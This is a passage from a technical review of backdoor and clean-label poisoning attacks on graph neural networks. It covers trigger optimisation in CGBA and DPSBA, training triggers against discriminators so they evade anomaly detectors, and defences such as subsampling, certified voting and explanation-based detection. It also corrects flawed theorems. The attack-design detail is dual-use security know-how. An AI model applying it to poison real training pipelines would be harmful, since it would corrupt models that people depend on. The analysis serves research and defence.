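A node's features and its neighbours compete with the trigger in the same way. *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with CGBA, which changes 5% of a node's features. CGBA chooses target-class nodes with low confidence and few neighbours, and uses an explanation method to find the most influential features. It then optimises one set of trigger values to increase the surrogate's confidence in the target class, penalising changes that make a node too different from its neighbours or its original state.

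CGBA poisoned 1% to 2% of the training nodes and succeeded 93.9% to 100% of the time on three citation networks. Clean accuracy fell by at most about 0.4 percentage points. A version of Xu and Picek's attack that used random features in random nodes succeeded only 40.6% to 83.2% of the time. Keeping true labels therefore need not reduce attack success or clean accuracy much if the attacker optimises the trigger.

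Some of CGBA's success may not depend on the backdoor. The attacker designs the trigger to look like evidence for the target class, so a clean model might also misclassify some of the altered nodes. The reported success rates do not separate these misclassifications from those caused by poisoned training.

Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, describe a different attack, also called CGBA. It copies the largest feature values from a well-connected target-class node into other nodes of that class. They also tested the attack with false labels in the same setting, using randomly chosen nodes. The table averages their results over all target classes for GraphSAGE, another common type of graph neural network.

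| Dataset | True labels | False labels | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.4% | 95.8% | 15.4 |
| CiteSeer | 98.1% | 99.5% | 1.4 |
| PubMed | 76.0% | 82.2% | 6.2 |
| Flickr | 98.8% | 99.5% | 0.7 |

The averages hide large differences between classes. For one class in Cora, true labels reduced the success rate from 98.5% to 47.6%. In another experiment on that class, pruning edges between dissimilar nodes raised the clean-label success rate from 58.5% to 91.5%. Xing and colleagues explain that pruning removed clean edges and so made the trigger more influential. This directly supports the idea that a node's genuine neighbours compete with the trigger.

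*Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) reports larger drops in success rate when attacks designed to use false labels must keep the true ones. On PubMed, with 100 poisoned nodes and true labels, GTA succeeded 38.4% of the time, DPGBA 64.2% and UGBA 71.1%. Tripling the number of poisoned nodes changed these rates by less than half a percentage point. The set-up matters, however, because Xing and colleagues obtained 82.3% to 96.4% with a clean-label version of UGBA on the same dataset.

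Zhang, Ma and Dai also measured how often trigger nodes were among the most important nodes for a prediction. On Cora, they made up only 21.0% of the top three for GTA and 42.4% for UGBA. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive a limit on the attack's success from this share, $\gamma$:

$$P\big(f(v)=y_t\big)\le 2d\,\exp\left(-\frac{\deg(v)\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\lVert\mu_{y_t}-\mu_{y_v}\rVert_2^2}{2dS^2}\right)$$

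Here $d$ is the number of features, $S$ is the largest size a feature can have, and $\mu_{y_t}$ and $\mu_{y_v}$ are the average features of the target class and the node's own class. The limit falls as a node gains neighbours and rises as the trigger becomes more important, but it is too loose to predict actual success rates. PubMed has 500 features, and for a node with four neighbours and $\gamma=0.2$, the limit is about 6 even if the two classes are as far apart as possible, while a probability can be at most 1.

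Their own attack, Ba-Logic, trains the trigger generator to make the trigger important to the prediction, and poisons nodes that a clean model is uncertain about. They report that it outperforms the existing attacks when poisoned nodes keep their true labels.

### Is the competition stronger for whole graphs?

*Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* claims that the competition is especially strong in graph classification, because target-class graphs often contain rich structures that the model learns easily. A whole graph also usually contains more genuine evidence than a node's immediate neighbourhood. But the study does not compare graphs with nodes, and the strength of the evidence matters more than the amount. In the simple model above, the push on the trigger depends on how strongly the content supports the label, so a small molecule with one decisive chemical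 group could compete harder with the trigger than a large graph with ambiguous features.

The available results show no consistent difference between node-level and graph-level attacks in how much keeping true labels lowers their success rates. On the AIDS molecules, the random-subgraph attack's success rate fell by 48 percentage points with true labels, but GTA's fell by only about one. Xing and colleagues' node-level averages fell by 1 to 15 points. For GTA, the drop even looks larger on nodes. In Zhang and Dai's experiments with false labels, it succeeded 86.6% of the time on PubMed without a defence, compared with the 38.4% that Zhang, Ma and Dai found with true labels. These two figures come from different experiments, so the size of the gap is unreliable, but they do not support the claim that whole graphs are harder to manipulate stealthily.

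None of these studies compares how much true labels weaken node-level and graph-level attacks under matched conditions. A fair test would use the same trigger, the same poisoning rate and tasks on which clean models are equally confident. Bitcoin transactions would be a good candidate, since researchers have classified them at both levels. The effect of true labels on detection is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues report AUC with both kinds of label only for the AIDS dataset, and the node-level studies do not compare how anomalous the same attack looks with true and false labels.

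## An attack that learns normal-looking triggers, and the defences it faced

Wang and colleagues designed DPSBA (Distribution-Preserving Stealthy Backdoor Attack) to test whether a backdoor on whole graphs can succeed often and still be hard to detect. It keeps the true labels and trains its triggers against two networks built to recognise them. DPSBA succeeded about as often as GTA, and its poisoned graphs were much harder to detect. But in most tests, a detector could still separate the poisoned graphs from clean ones better than chance.

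### Choosing graphs and nodes

DPSBA first trains a surrogate model on clean data. It then poisons the target-class graphs that the surrogate scores as least likely to belong to that class, because uncertain graphs make a model rely more on the trigger.

Clean-label poisoning can alter a large share of the target class even when it poisons a small share of the training set, as the earlier AIDS example showed. If the target class makes up a fraction $\pi$ of the training set, the attacker alters a fraction $\gamma/\pi$ of that class. Wang and colleagues targeted the smallest class in each dataset and trained on half the graphs. If the split kept the classes in proportion, the numbers were roughly as follows.

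| Dataset | Poisoned graphs | Target-class training graphs | Share of class poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 15 | 50 | 30% |
| AIDS | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| PROTEINS_full | 28 | 225 | 12% |
| FRANKENSTEIN | 108 | 968 | 11% |

With shares this large, many of the "hard" graphs cannot be very hard to classify. A clean GCN misclassifies only about 14 of every 1,000 AIDS graphs, so it probably classifies most of the 50 poisoned ones correctly.

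To place a trigger of $M$ nodes, DPSBA takes the $2M$ nodes with the most neighbours and removes each in turn to see how much the surrogate's output changes:

$$S(v)=\big|f_\theta(G\setminus v)-f_\theta(G)\big|$$

The attack replaces the $M$ nodes with the largest changes. For a four-node trigger in a molecule, it tests eight well-connected atoms and replaces four. Replacing influential nodes may also remove some of the genuine evidence that competes with the trigger.

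Two small networks then generate the trigger from the nodes it replaces. The topology generator turns the connections between these nodes into a score for each pair and adds an edge where the score exceeds 0.5. The feature generator transforms the nodes' original features. Each graph therefore receives its own trigger, as in GTA.

### The two discriminators

As in DPGBA, the generators train against networks that learn to recognise triggers. DPSBA uses one such discriminator for structure and another for features. Each estimates the probability $D(G)$ that a graph is clean and learns to maximise

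$$L_d=\sum_{G\in\mathcal G_c}\log D(G)+\sum_{G\in\mathcal G_b}\log\big(1-D(G_{g_t})\big)$$

where $\mathcal G_c$ is the set of clean graphs, $\mathcal G_b$ is the set of graphs chosen for poisoning and $G_{g_t}$ is a graph with its trigger inserted. The generators try to minimise the same quantity while also making the attack succeed. Written as one formula, their objective is

$$\min_{\omega_t,\,\omega_f}\ \sum_{G\in\mathcal G_b}-\log f_{\theta^*}(G_{g_t})_{y_t}+\alpha L_d^{(t)}+\beta L_d^{(f)}$$

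Here $\omega_t$ and $\omega_f$ are the parameters of the topology and feature generators, and $f_{\theta^*}(\cdot)_{y_t}$ is the surrogate's probability for the target class. The first term rewards triggers that make the surrogate assign high probability to the target class. The second and third terms penalise unusual connections and unusual features, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ respectively.

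Suppose a change to the trigger's connections raises the structure discriminator's estimate from 0.1 to 0.9 but lowers the surrogate's probability for the target class from 0.9 to 0.5. With $\alpha=1$, the penalty falls by 2.2 and the attack loss rises by 0.6, so the change lowers the generator's total loss. With $\alpha=0.1$, the same change would raise the total loss.

DPSBA trains the topology generator and its discriminator first, then the feature generator and its discriminator, and repeats the cycle three times. It updates the surrogate model on the poisoned data after each stage so that the generators are trained against a model that has begun to learn the backdoor.

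As printed, the attack loss covers only graphs that already belong to the target class, so the generators are never trained on graphs from other classes, which are the ones that matter at test time. If the surrogate already gives a poisoned graph a target-class probability of 0.95, the attack loss is only 0.05 and the graph adds little to training. This is another reason to choose graphs on which the surrogate is uncertain.

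### Success and detection in twelve tests

Wang and colleagues tested DPSBA on four datasets and three types of classifier, with four-node triggers in 5% of the training graphs. Each cell below gives the success rate followed by SIGNET's detection AUC.

| Dataset | GCN | GIN | SAGPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 94.8% / 72.7% | 95.9% / 73.7% | 98.9% / 77.2% |
| PROTEINS_full | 73.9% / 60.1% | 87.9% / 63.0% | 94.2% / 69.2% |
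| FRANKENSTEIN | 98.4% / 69.0% | 99.8% / 73.5% | 100% / 60.1% |
| ENZYMES | 96.7% / 66.1% | 99.3% / 41.2% | 100% / 49.9% |

DPSBA's AUC was 5 to 35 percentage points lower than GTA's in all twelve tests. DPSBA's success rate was higher than GTA's in nine tests, the same in one and slightly lower in two. On AIDS with a GCN, GTA succeeded 93.2% of the time with an AUC of 99.3%. DPSBA reduced clean accuracy by at most 4.9 percentage points.

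Most of these AUCs are well above 50%, the attacker's ideal. Only ENZYMES with SAGPool comes close, and ENZYMES with GIN falls below 50%.

The comparison with GTA also involves a difference in labels, because GTA used false labels here and DPSBA kept the true ones. But on AIDS, GTA still had an AUC of 98.1% with true labels, so keeping true labels cannot explain most of DPSBA's advantage.

Wang and colleagues do not report how often a clean model gives the target label to graphs with DPSBA's triggers. The generators learn to make the surrogate predict the target class, so some of their triggers might mislead a model that has no backdoor. This omission matters most on FRANKENSTEIN, where even a clean model makes many errors.

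### The price of stealth

Wang and colleagues removed the components one at a time to measure what each contributes. The figures match the GCN results above, and each cell again gives the success rate, then the AUC.

| Version | PROTEINS_full | AIDS |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 73.9% / 60.1% | 94.8% / 72.7% |
| No selection of hard graphs | 71.0% / 60.2% | 91.3% / 72.6% |
| No selection of nodes | 70.7% / 59.0% | 93.7% / 71.3% |
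| No feature generator | 71.8% / 59.0% | 85.7% / 67.3% |
| No topology generator | 69.1% / 54.7% | 93.7% / 71.4% |
| No adversarial training | 90.9% / 90.2% | 99.5% / 93.7% |

Adversarial training made by far the largest difference. On PROTEINS_full, it lowered the AUC by 30 percentage points and attack success by 17. On AIDS, it lowered the AUC by 21 points and attack success by less than five. Greater stealth therefore reduced attack success on both datasets, but much more on PROTEINS_full, where the graphs are larger and the trigger makes up a smaller share of each one. Two datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

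The version without adversarial training was also easier to detect on PROTEINS_full than any of the earlier attacks, whose detection AUCs with a GCN ranged from 64.7% to 79.2%. It kept the true labels, but its generators were trained only for attack success and produced very unusual triggers. Zhang and Dai saw the same tendency in node-level attacks.

Selecting hard graphs and influential nodes added only one to three points of attack success. Wang and colleagues averaged ten runs but did not report how much the runs varied, so some of these gains could be due to chance.

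An attacker can adjust the trade-off by changing the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. As Wang and colleagues raised them from 0.1 to 100, both the success rate and the AUC tended to fall. Beyond a certain point the AUC levelled off, so the penalties apparently cannot remove every difference that SIGNET detects.

### Unknown classifiers and other detectors

In the twelve tests, the surrogate was the same type of model as the victim's, but Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the victim's model type. They therefore also used a GCN surrogate to attack the other two classifiers. Success rates ranged from 81.3% to 99.4%, so the attack does not depend on guessing the victim's architecture.

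Some of these rates were higher than with a matching surrogate. Wang and colleagues suggest that a simpler surrogate, such as a GCN, produces triggers that generalise better, while stronger surrogates produce overly specialised ones. Their results give this mixed support, since for the same victim the GCN surrogate did better than a matching one in two of six comparisons and worse in the other four.

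The choice of detector mattered more. Wang and colleagues scored DPSBA's graphs with two detectors besides SIGNET and obtained these AUCs.

| Detector | PROTEINS_full | AIDS | FRANKENSTEIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGNET | 60.1% | 72.7% | 69.0% |
| OCGIN | 55.2% | 86.5% | 72.1% |
| GLocalKD | 50.2% | 31.5% | 46.6% |

OCGIN detected the poisoned AIDS molecules considerably better than SIGNET did. Reversing GLocalKD's ranking would raise its score from 31.5% to 68.5%, but a defender would need some known poisoned graphs to learn that the ranking should be reversed.

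None of these detectors was trained on DPSBA triggers. Wang and colleagues have published their code, so a defender could run the attack on trusted graphs and train a classifier to recognise the graphs it produces. This might work despite the discriminators, because triggers that fool one network during training may not fool a new one trained afterwards. Wang and colleagues did not test this defence.

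They also adapted the attack to the FRANKENSTEIN dataset. Because it is so sensitive to feature changes, they stopped training the feature generator early and relied mainly on structural changes. An attacker would need to discover this sensitivity before choosing when to stop. The FRANKENSTEIN AUCs therefore come from a tuned version of DPSBA, and an attacker who uses the default procedure may not get the same results.

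### Removing the most anomalous graphs

Wang and colleagues also used SIGNET to discard the 5% of AIDS training graphs with the highest anomaly scores. The earlier attacks then succeeded much less often, but DPSBA's success rate barely changed. The researchers conclude that a backdoor can survive even when a detector finds most of the poisoned data.

DPSBA's result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because they do not report how many of its graphs the filter removed, and the AUC suggests that it removed few. Assume that the scores of clean and poisoned graphs follow normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is then

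$$d=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

which is about 0.85 for DPSBA and 3.5 for GTA. If the filter discards 50 of 1,000 graphs and 50 are poisoned, it catches about 10 of DPSBA's and 43 of GTA's. DPSBA would have survived mainly because about 40 of its poisoned graphs stayed in the training set.

Under the same assumptions, even removing 20% of the training set would catch only about 24 of DPSBA's 50 poisoned graphs, and it would discard about 176 clean ones. The 5% filter also favoured the defender, because it matched the poisoning rate, which a real defender would not know.

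Still, a backdoor can probably survive the removal of most poisoned graphs, because those that remain pair the trigger with the target label. In the earlier example of a pattern that occurs in 1% of clean graphs, 92% of the training graphs with the pattern had the target label. If a filter removed four fifths of the poisoned graphs, that share would still be 76%. For a pattern that occurs in 0.1% of clean graphs, the same filter would reduce the share from 99% to 96%.

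A model may need only a few poisoned examples to learn an effective trigger. When Wang and colleagues raised DPSBA's poisoning rate from 1% to 7%, the attack's success rate rose, but each increase added less than the one before.

### Randomised subsampling

A defender can also try to stop the trigger from working without finding it. Zhang and colleagues adapted randomised subsampling to do this. For each input graph, the defender makes 100 copies, keeps a random 10% of the node pairs in each copy and deletes any edges between the other pairs. The model classifies every copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. A small trigger will be missing from most copies, so it has little influence on the prediction.

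The method can guarantee that a sufficiently small trigger won't change the result, even if the model has a backdoor. Let $s$ be the number of node pairs in the graph, $z$ the number kept in each copy and $R$ the number that the trigger changes. Let $\underline{p_l}$ be a lower bound on the probability that a random copy of the clean graph receives the winning label $l$. The label cannot change if

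$$\frac{\binom{s-R}{z}}{\binom{s}{z}}>1.5-\underline{p_l}$$

The left side is the probability that a copy contains none of the changed pairs. The model gives such a copy the same label as before, so the trigger can affect only the other copies. The inequality ensures that the winning label keeps more than half of the vote even if all of those switch to another label.

With 100 copies, this guarantee covers triggers of at most three nodes, however large the graph is. Even when all the copies agree, the lower bound at the 99.9% confidence level used by Zhang and colleagues is about 93.3%, which makes the right side 0.567. The left side is roughly $0.9^R$, or 0.59 for five changed pairs and 0.53 for six. A three-node trigger can change only three pairs, but a four-node trigger can change six, which is too many. A few hundred copies could extend the guarantee to four nodes, but not five.

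The default Twitter trigger can change up to 78 pairs, far more than the method can certify. Zhang and colleagues report that in practice the defence still lowered the attack success rate by 39 percentage points and accuracy by two. However, one of their tables lists a success rate of 35% with the defence, which would be a drop of 47 points. When the trigger grew to 30% of the average graph, the defence lowered the success rate by less than one point.

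The defender also has to train the model on subsampled graphs. Without this step, the model had to classify copies unlike anything in its training data. The attack succeeded 97% of the time, and clean accuracy was only 48%, compared with 71% after such training.

Wang and colleagues report that DPSBA kept a high success rate under subsampling on three datasets. They credit its compact trigger and its use of both structure and features. The second reason is more convincing, because Zhang and colleagues found that subsampling works better against small triggers. The version Zhang and colleagues used deletes only edges, so unusual node features would remain in every subsampled copy of a graph. Wang and colleagues may have tested a weaker version, because they describe removing random subgraphs during training but do not mention a vote at test time.

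Zhang and colleagues also tried to locate triggers by searching for dense subgraphs. Even when given the trigger's size, the search found the trigger in only 13% of the Bitcoin graphs, 5% of the Twitter graphs and 2% of the COLLAB graphs. Removing the subgraphs it found left attack success rates of 71% to 77% and considerably reduced clean accuracy.

### Guarantees from voting

Newer methods avoid random sampling and give guarantees that hold with certainty. *AGNNCert* (2025) describes one called GNNCert, which uses a fixed hash function to assign each edge of an input graph to one of several subgraphs. A classifier labels each subgraph, and each label counts as one vote towards the final prediction, which is decided by majority. Changing an edge can affect only one vote. GNNCert generally protects against changes to either edges or features, not both, and does not protect against attackers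 who add nodes.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, extend the idea to poisoned training data. Their defence, PGNNCert, divides every training graph into $S$ subgraphs, trains a separate classifier on each group of subgraphs and lets the classifiers vote. One version assigns each edge to a single group, so a changed edge can alter only one classifier. If the winning label has $n_a$ votes and the runner-up has $n_b$, the result is safe as long as the number of altered classifiers is at most about

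$$\frac{n_a-n_b}{2}$$

PGNNCert covers any mixture of changes to edges, nodes and features, and works for node and graph classification. When an attacker changes a node's features, every edge attached to that node counts towards the limit.

A 5% poisoning rate exceeds this limit on small molecules. If an attacker changed just one edge in each of 50 AIDS molecules, the winning label would need a lead of about 100 votes to guarantee safety, which requires at least 100 classifiers. An average molecule has only 16 bonds, so at least 84 of its 100 subgraphs would be empty. The guarantee is designed for the worst case, in which every change affects a different classifier, so PGNNCert could still weaken an attack that it cannot certify against.

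PGNNCert's guarantee also compares the poisoned model with one trained on clean data. If a trigger also misleads the clean model, PGNNCert can certify that the wrong label will not change.

### Looking at what the model relies on

Explanation-based defences examine how a model uses a graph, so they could still detect a trigger that looks normal. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, Jiang and Li (2022) propose one that measures how much a prediction depends on the most important part of a graph, and report that it considerably reduced attack success rates.

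Downer, Wang and Wang (2024) found in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* that the subgraphs returned by GNNExplainer often mixed trigger nodes with normal ones or missed part of the trigger, so they combined seven measurements. Some describe the explanation, such as how confident the model is when given only the important subgraph. Others record how quickly GNNExplainer converges on an explanation, on the theory that a strong trigger usually makes the search easier. One measures how unevenly edges are distributed across the original graph.

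The defender computes the measurements for a set of clean graphs and sets each threshold at the 25th or 75th percentile. A training graph counts as poisoned if enough of its measurements cross their thresholds in the expected direction. Downer and colleagues scored the results with F1, which combines the share of flagged graphs that are really poisoned (precision) with the share of poisoned graphs that the detector flags (recall):

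$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Their best results on individual datasets were 0.911 against random triggers, 0.884 against clean-label triggers and 0.846 against motifs. The averages were lower, and ranged from 0.707 to 0.797 across six types of attack when the rule required two measurements.

These scores are hard to apply to a realistic training set. When the rule required all seven measurements, it flagged almost no clean-label attacks and averaged 12.9% accuracy. A detector that flags nothing is right only about the clean graphs, so about 87% of the graphs in that evaluation must have been poisoned. Flagging every graph would have given an F1 of about 0.93, above the method's average of 0.828. The evidence is stronger for random triggers, where poisoned graphs seem to have made up a little under half of the total and flagging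 everything would have scored about 0.64, compared with the method's 0.809.

At a 5% poisoning rate, false alarms would be a much bigger problem. The best rule against clean-label attacks flagged a graph if even one measurement crossed its threshold, and each threshold is set so that about a quarter of clean graphs cross it. In a training set with 950 clean and 50 poisoned graphs, the rule would flag at least 237 clean ones. Even if it caught every poisoned graph, its F1 could not exceed 0.30.

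Downer and colleagues also designed an attack to evade their own defence. It adds one edge at a time, choosing edges to which GNNExplainer should give little weight. The defence's average F1 against this attack was 0.723 when the rule required two measurements, compared with 0.786 for random triggers. The attack succeeded only 61% to 67% of the time. Their results suggest that stronger attacks are easier to detect, the same conflict Wang and colleagues found with anomaly detectors.

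This kind of defence might work against DPSBA, because DPSBA's discriminators penalise triggers that look unusual but do nothing to hide the model's reliance on them. Downer and colleagues did not test DPSBA, and problems with the source code prevented them from testing GTA. *DMGNN* (2024) also uses explanations and aims to handle triggers that resemble normal data, which it argues existing removal methods cannot do. It acknowledges that a graph can have several valid explanations, so removing the parts that one explanation identifies may leave some of the trigger behind.

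## Are graph-level attacks inherently easier to detect?

Most of DPSBA's poisoned graphs remained easier to detect than chance, although the attack optimises them to look normal. Wang and colleagues suggest a general reason, claiming that backdoor attacks on graph classification "inherently suffer greater distributional shift" than attacks on nodes. Their two theorems about shift and detection do not establish this claim. A less formal argument, based on how much of the data a defender examines at once, is stronger, but a defender can partly get around it.

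### The argument

Both theorems use the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$\text{TV}(P,P')=\max_A|P'(A)-P(A)|=\frac12\int|p'(x)-p(x)|\,dx$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of clean graphs, $P'$ is the distribution of poisoned graphs, and $p$ and $p'$ are their densities. If 70% of poisoned graphs and 20% of clean graphs contain a certain pattern, and no other event has a larger gap in probability between the two distributions, the TV is 0.5. A TV of 0 means the distributions are identical, and a TV of 1 means they do not overlap.

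The argument has four steps:

1. A trigger of $M$ nodes in a graph of $N$ nodes shifts the graph's average vector by $M/N$ times the trigger's deviation from normal nodes.
2. A shift in the average vector guarantees a minimum TV between clean and poisoned graphs.
3. The same trigger causes a smaller TV in node classification.
4. A larger TV makes poisoned graphs easier to detect.

The shift in step 1 follows from the pooling formula derived earlier and is correct for a mean readout. The other steps all need corrections or extra assumptions.

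### From a shifted average to a minimum TV

Wang and colleagues state the minimum as

$$\text{TV}_G\ge\frac12\,\lVert\mu_t-\mu\rVert_1\cdot\frac MN$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences between the entries of two vectors. They attribute this step to a variant of Pinsker's inequality. But Pinsker's inequality gives a maximum for the TV, in terms of another measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and does not mention averages.

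The stated minimum cannot hold for all features. Multiplying every feature by 10 would leave clean and poisoned graphs exactly as distinguishable as before, so the total variation distance (TV) between them would stay the same. But the minimum would become ten times as large and could exceed 1, which is impossible for a TV.

A correct version needs features with a limited range. Suppose that a feature $x$ always lies between $a$ and $b$, and let $m$ be the midpoint. Both densities integrate to 1, so subtracting $m$ from $x$ does not change the difference between the two averages:

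$$\big|E_{P'}[x]-E_P[x]\big|=\left|\int(x-m)\big(p'(x)-p(x)\big)dx\right|\le\frac{b-a}{2}\int|p'(x)-p(x)|\,dx=(b-a)\,\text{TV}$$

The TV is therefore at least the shift divided by $b-a$. For vectors, the same result holds with $b-a$ replaced by $B$, the largest possible distance $\lVert x-x'\rVert_1$ between two vectors:

$$\text{TV}_G\ge\frac{\lVert\mu_t-\mu\rVert_1}{B}\cdot\frac MN$$

This matches the published formula when $B=2$. One such case is a molecule where each atom's features are a single 1 and otherwise zeros. The graph's average then gives the share of each type of atom, and two such averages can differ by at most 2. The formula may not hold for a network's hidden vectors, whose entries can be much larger.

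Even the corrected minimum can be far below the true TV. Suppose an attacker replaces four carbon atoms with iodine in every poisoned molecule of 16 atoms. The share of carbon falls by 0.25 and that of iodine rises by the same amount, so the TV is at least 0.25. But if clean molecules never contain four iodine atoms, the true TV is 1.

The minimum can also be zero when an attack fits a different trigger to each graph, as GTA and DPSBA do. If half of the poisoned molecules gain carbon and lose oxygen while the other half do the reverse, the changes cancel out in the overall average, though each molecule may still look strange.

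### A weak guarantee for large graphs

The trigger's deviation cannot exceed $B$, so the guaranteed TV is at most $M/N$. This limit is about 0.25 for a four-node trigger in an average AIDS molecule. For a three-node trigger, it is 0.005 in an average WinMal call graph and 0.0005 in an average Android call graph.

Wang and colleagues state their theorem for triggers much smaller than the graph, where its guarantee is weakest. The theorem therefore gives almost no reason to think that a poisoned call graph has to look unusual. An attacker still cannot conclude that large graphs are safe to poison, because TV can be large even when its guaranteed minimum is small.

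### The comparison with nodes

For node classification, Wang and colleagues approximate the TV as $\delta M/N$, which they describe as heuristic. They conclude that the graph-level TV is larger "if $c>\delta$", where $c$ is half the trigger's deviation. They neither derive nor measure $\delta$, so the condition assumes what they set out to prove. Their corollary omits this condition.

The two TVs also seem to compare different things. In a network, $M/N$ makes sense as the share of all nodes that belong to triggers, so the node-level TV appears to compare the whole network before and after the attack, and most nodes are clean in both cases. The graph-level TV compares only poisoned graphs with clean ones. If 5% of the training graphs are poisoned, comparing the whole training set before and after the attack would give 5% of that TV.

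A fairer comparison looks at the representation of the node under attack. Wang and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from the same reasoning. Suppose that a node has $d$ neighbours, and that a layer averages the node's vector with theirs. If $\mu_v$ is the original average and the node gains one trigger neighbour with the vector $x_t$, the new average is

$$\frac{(d+1)\mu_v+x_t}{d+2}=\mu_v+\frac{1}{d+2}\,(x_t-\mu_v)$$

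The average shifts by $1/(d+2)$ of the trigger's deviation. This is more than the graph's shift of $M/N$ whenever

$$d+2<\frac NM$$

With four-node triggers, $N/M$ is 3.9 for an average AIDS molecule, so only a node with a single neighbour shifts more than the molecule does. For an average graph in PROTEINS_full, $N/M$ is 9.8, so nodes with up to seven neighbours shift more than the graph does.

A larger shift is not always easier to detect, because some averages naturally vary more than others. The table below adds the AUC of the one-feature detector used earlier to study trigger share. As before, values are independent and trigger nodes deviate by three standard deviations. The AUCs are calculated for inputs of average size, not measured in experiments.

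| Input | Trigger nodes in the average | Shift, as a share of the deviation | Calculated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS molecule | 4 | 25% | 98% |
| PROTEINS_full graph | 4 | 10% | 91% |
| Cora paper | 1 | 17% | 80% |
| OGB-arxiv paper | 1 | 6% | 70% |
| WinMal call graph | 3 | 0.5% | 60% |

The average for the Cora paper shifts more than the average for the protein graph, but the shift is harder to detect because an average over a few nodes varies more than an average over 39. The calculation therefore favours Wang and colleagues' conclusion for small graphs, though for a reason their theorem leaves out. For the large call graphs, it favours the opposite conclusion.

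The result also depends on the trigger. If the attacker linked three trigger nodes directly to the Cora paper, the AUC would rise to about 98%, the same as for the AIDS molecule. Neighbours in a citation network also tend to be similar, so their averages would vary differently from those of the independent values assumed here. The calculation shows that neither kind of attack is always easier to detect, but it doesn't establish which is easier in practice.

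### What TV implies about detection

In their theorem on detection, Wang and colleagues claim that any detector satisfies

$$\text{AUC}\ge\frac{1+\text{TV}}{2}$$

The theorem that every detector has an AUC of at least $(1+\text{TV})/2$ is false. A detector that gives every graph the same score has an AUC of 50%, if ties count as half, even when the TV is 1. Since a TV is never negative, the theorem would also rule out any AUC below 50%, but the same paper reports an AUC of 31.5% for GLocalKD on the AIDS molecules. The proof starts from the claim that the best detector reaches $(1+\text{TV})/2$ and concludes that no detector can do worse, but the best detector's score is only an upper bound on the others' scores.

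The correct relation follows from the ROC curve. Suppose that a defender flags every graph whose score exceeds a threshold. Let $x$ be the share of clean graphs flagged and $y$ the share of poisoned graphs flagged. Lowering the threshold traces a curve of $y$ against $x$, and the AUC is the area under it. By the definition of TV, $y$ can never exceed $x$ by more than the TV. It cannot exceed 1 either, so

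$$\text{AUC}\le\int_0^1\min(1,\ x+\text{TV})\,dx=\frac12+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

For the other side, consider a defender who knows both distributions and flags exactly those graphs that are more likely to be poisoned than clean under them. For this rule, $y-x$ equals the TV. A yes-or-no rule has an AUC of $\frac12+\frac{y-x}{2}$, so the best possible detector satisfies

$$\frac12+\frac{\text{TV}}{2}\ \le\ \text{AUC}_{\text{best}}\ \le\ \frac12+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

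Wang and colleagues' formula therefore gives a minimum AUC for the best detector only. A larger TV raises that minimum but does not always make detection easier. The best AUC lies between 70% and 82% with a TV of 0.4, and between 75% and 87.5% with a TV of 0.5. These ranges overlap, so the data with the smaller TV could have the higher best AUC.

The upper limit is useful because it turns a measured AUC into a minimum TV:

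$$\text{TV}\ge1-\sqrt{2(1-\text{AUC})}$$

If we ignore sampling error, SIGNET's AUC of 72.65% against DPSBA on AIDS implies a TV of at least 0.26, and OCGIN's AUC of 86.52% against the same attack implies a TV of at least 0.48. The TV depends on the graphs and not on the detector, so the higher minimum applies. For GTA, SIGNET's AUC of 99.34% implies a TV of at least 0.89.

A low AUC gives no such information. Suppose a detector scores half of the clean graphs 1 and the other half 3, and scores every poisoned graph 2. Its AUC is 50%, but a defender who flagged every score of 2 would catch all the poisoned graphs with no false alarms. The TV here is 1. A detector can also fail because it does not measure the feature that the attacker changed.

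One of Wang and colleagues' corollaries still holds. If the TV approaches 0, the AUC of every detector approaches 50%, so an attacker who matched the distribution of clean graphs would be undetectable. Wang and colleagues cite overlapping histograms of SIGNET's scores as evidence that DPSBA gets closer to matching that distribution, but the overlap shows only that SIGNET has trouble separating the graphs. OCGIN's result suggests that on AIDS, DPSBA is still far from a TV of 0.

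### How much the defender examines at once

A better reason to expect graph-level attacks to be more visible is that a defender can examine each graph whole. Dai and colleagues attached three trigger nodes to each of 160 papers in OGB-arxiv, a network of 169,343 papers. Those 480 trigger nodes equal about 0.3% of the network. In a molecule from the AIDS dataset, the trigger makes up four of about 16 atoms, or about a quarter.

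The 160 triggers have at most 640 edges, including those that join them to the papers, while the network has about 1.17 million, so statistics for the whole network would hardly change. The defender also has only one network and cannot learn from examples what a normal network looks like, whereas someone who classifies molecules has hundreds or thousands of them to compare.

However, these percentages describe different units. The table below gives both shares for both attacks. The calculations assume that 5% of the AIDS training graphs are poisoned, include only the 80% of OGB-arxiv that Dai and colleagues used for training, and define a neighbourhood as a paper, its 14 original neighbours and the trigger.

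| Trigger nodes as a share of | AIDS | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|
| All training data | 1.3% | 0.35% |
| One poisoned molecule or neighbourhood | 25% | 17% |

The 25% figure is measured on a single molecule and the 0.3% figure on an entire network, which explains most of the difference between them. The shares are much closer when measured on the same unit.

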